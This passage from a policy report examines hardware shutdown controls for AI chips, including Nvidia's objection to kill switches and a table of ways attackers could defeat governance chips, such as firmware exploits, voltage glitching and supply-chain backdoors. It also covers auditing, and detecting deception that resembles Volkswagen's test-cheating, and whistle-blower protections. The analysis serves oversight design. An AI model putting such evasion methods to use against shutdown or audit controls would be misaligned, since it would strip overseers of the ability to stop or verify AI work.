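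A switch built into chips would extend these powers across borders. Ansari warns that a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, would gain leverage that importing countries would resist. Governments could also misuse the controls against their own citizens, and established AI companies might influence the rules to hold back competitors or academic research. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which supporters often cite as a model, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot switch off a reactor remotely.

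Nvidia objects to all built-in kill switches. In an August 2025 blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a permanent kill switch outside the owner's control would give hackers and hostile states a single weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He also cited the Clipper chip, an American scheme from the 1990s that would have given the government access to encrypted telephone calls. Researchers found flaws in it, and it failed. Reber accepted optional monitoring or remote-wiping software that the user controls.

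Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying this, because foreign customers might avoid chips that Washington could disable. Chinese regulators had summoned the company a few days earlier over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. But the security argument does not depend on Nvidia's motives. It applies more strongly to remote stop orders than to expiring licences, because a stolen licence key lets chips run and does not halt them.

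### Could a lab defeat the hardware?

If outsiders held the keys, a lab might try to alter the chips. Ansari sorts possible attackers into three tiers:

| Attacker | Realistic methods | Suitable defence |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial companies | Mostly weaknesses in firmware or licence checks, and disguised workloads | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| Well-funded groups that are not states | Also side-channel analysis and voltage glitching, on selected chips | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
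| States with specialist laboratories | Also circuit editing, microprobing and reverse engineering; backdoors in the supply chain | Make tampering leave evidence that inspectors can find |

An attacker has to repeat the physical methods on each chip, while a backdoor added during design or manufacture could affect a whole production run. Ansari therefore considers a backdoor the more serious threat from states. Ansari also doubts that Petrie's blocks could stay as small as planned once engineers added protection against the second tier's methods.

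A large lab is hard to place in this scheme because it has a company's motives but may have a bigger budget than anyone in the second tier. Some AI developers, including Google, also design their own chips, which gives them access at the stage that Ansari worries about most. A regulator should have someone outside such a company check its chips for backdoors too.

Physical tampering looks unattractive for a lab that buys its chips. In Petrie's example, a clandestine project has a billion dollars to unlock 10,000 chips, or $100,000 each. At that rate, unlocking 100,000 chips would cost $10 billion, and many employees would have to take part or ignore it. The lab's data centres are also in known places. It would have easier options, such as disputing a shutdown order, delaying, or withholding the evidence that would lead to one.

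Ansari argues that governance chips need to be tamper-evident, not tamper-proof. Under this standard, an owner might alter a chip but could not hide the change from a later inspection. The standard works better against a lab than against a smuggler, because inspectors can return to the lab and its managers have a business to lose. It gives no protection during the days or months before an inspection.

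### Outside key-holders, auditors and whistle-blowers

Giving the licence key to an outside body would remove the lab's power to approve itself, and the chips would stop if the lab did nothing. But Ansari rates shared control, in which several parties must sign before a training run, as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to who should choose the signers or what happens if one does not respond.

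The outside body would also need information that did not come from the lab. Ansari notes that rules on computing power in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that companies report themselves.

Audits could supply better evidence. Ansari judges that site inspections are possible now, but that the most demanding AI audits, designed to detect active deception, are not yet feasible. A proposal under consideration in California would place independent verifiers inside AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Perez reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar arrangement in September and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day.

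Verifiers who work beside a lab's staff can see more than occasional visitors can, but they may come to depend on the staff for access and explanations. WoSign's case suggests that it is risky to let a lab choose and pay its own auditor, as certificate authorities normally do. A regulator could appoint AI auditors, rotate them between labs and pay them from a common fund.

The Volkswagen emissions case shows why auditors also need measurements that a company does not expect. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The company later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and a court sent two of its employees to prison for 40 and 84 months, as Perez recounts.

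An AI auditor could likewise compare a lab's reports with its electricity use. A data centre that was supposed to be idle but still drew full power would be easy to spot. But electricity meters would not show that a lab had stopped one model and started another, or that it was training a model when it claimed to be running a weather simulation. Auditors would need access to the machines to detect either of these.

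Employees may know about activity that no meter records. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff who report catastrophic risks if their jobs involve assessing or managing serious safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers but has no safety role may not qualify for the same protection. The law also requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

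Contracts can also discourage people from speaking out. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing valuable shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released former employees from those terms. A regulator could require labs to show that none of their contracts restrict reports about shutdown controls.

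Whistle-blowing is usually more likely when more people know the secret. If each person has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for five people and 64% for fifty, which still leaves about a one in three chance that none of the fifty reports it that year. The 2% rate is invented, and in practice colleagues influence one another. A regulator could find out sooner by giving operators a direct line to the licence authoriser and requiring them to call it whenever a manager tells them not to carry out a stop order.
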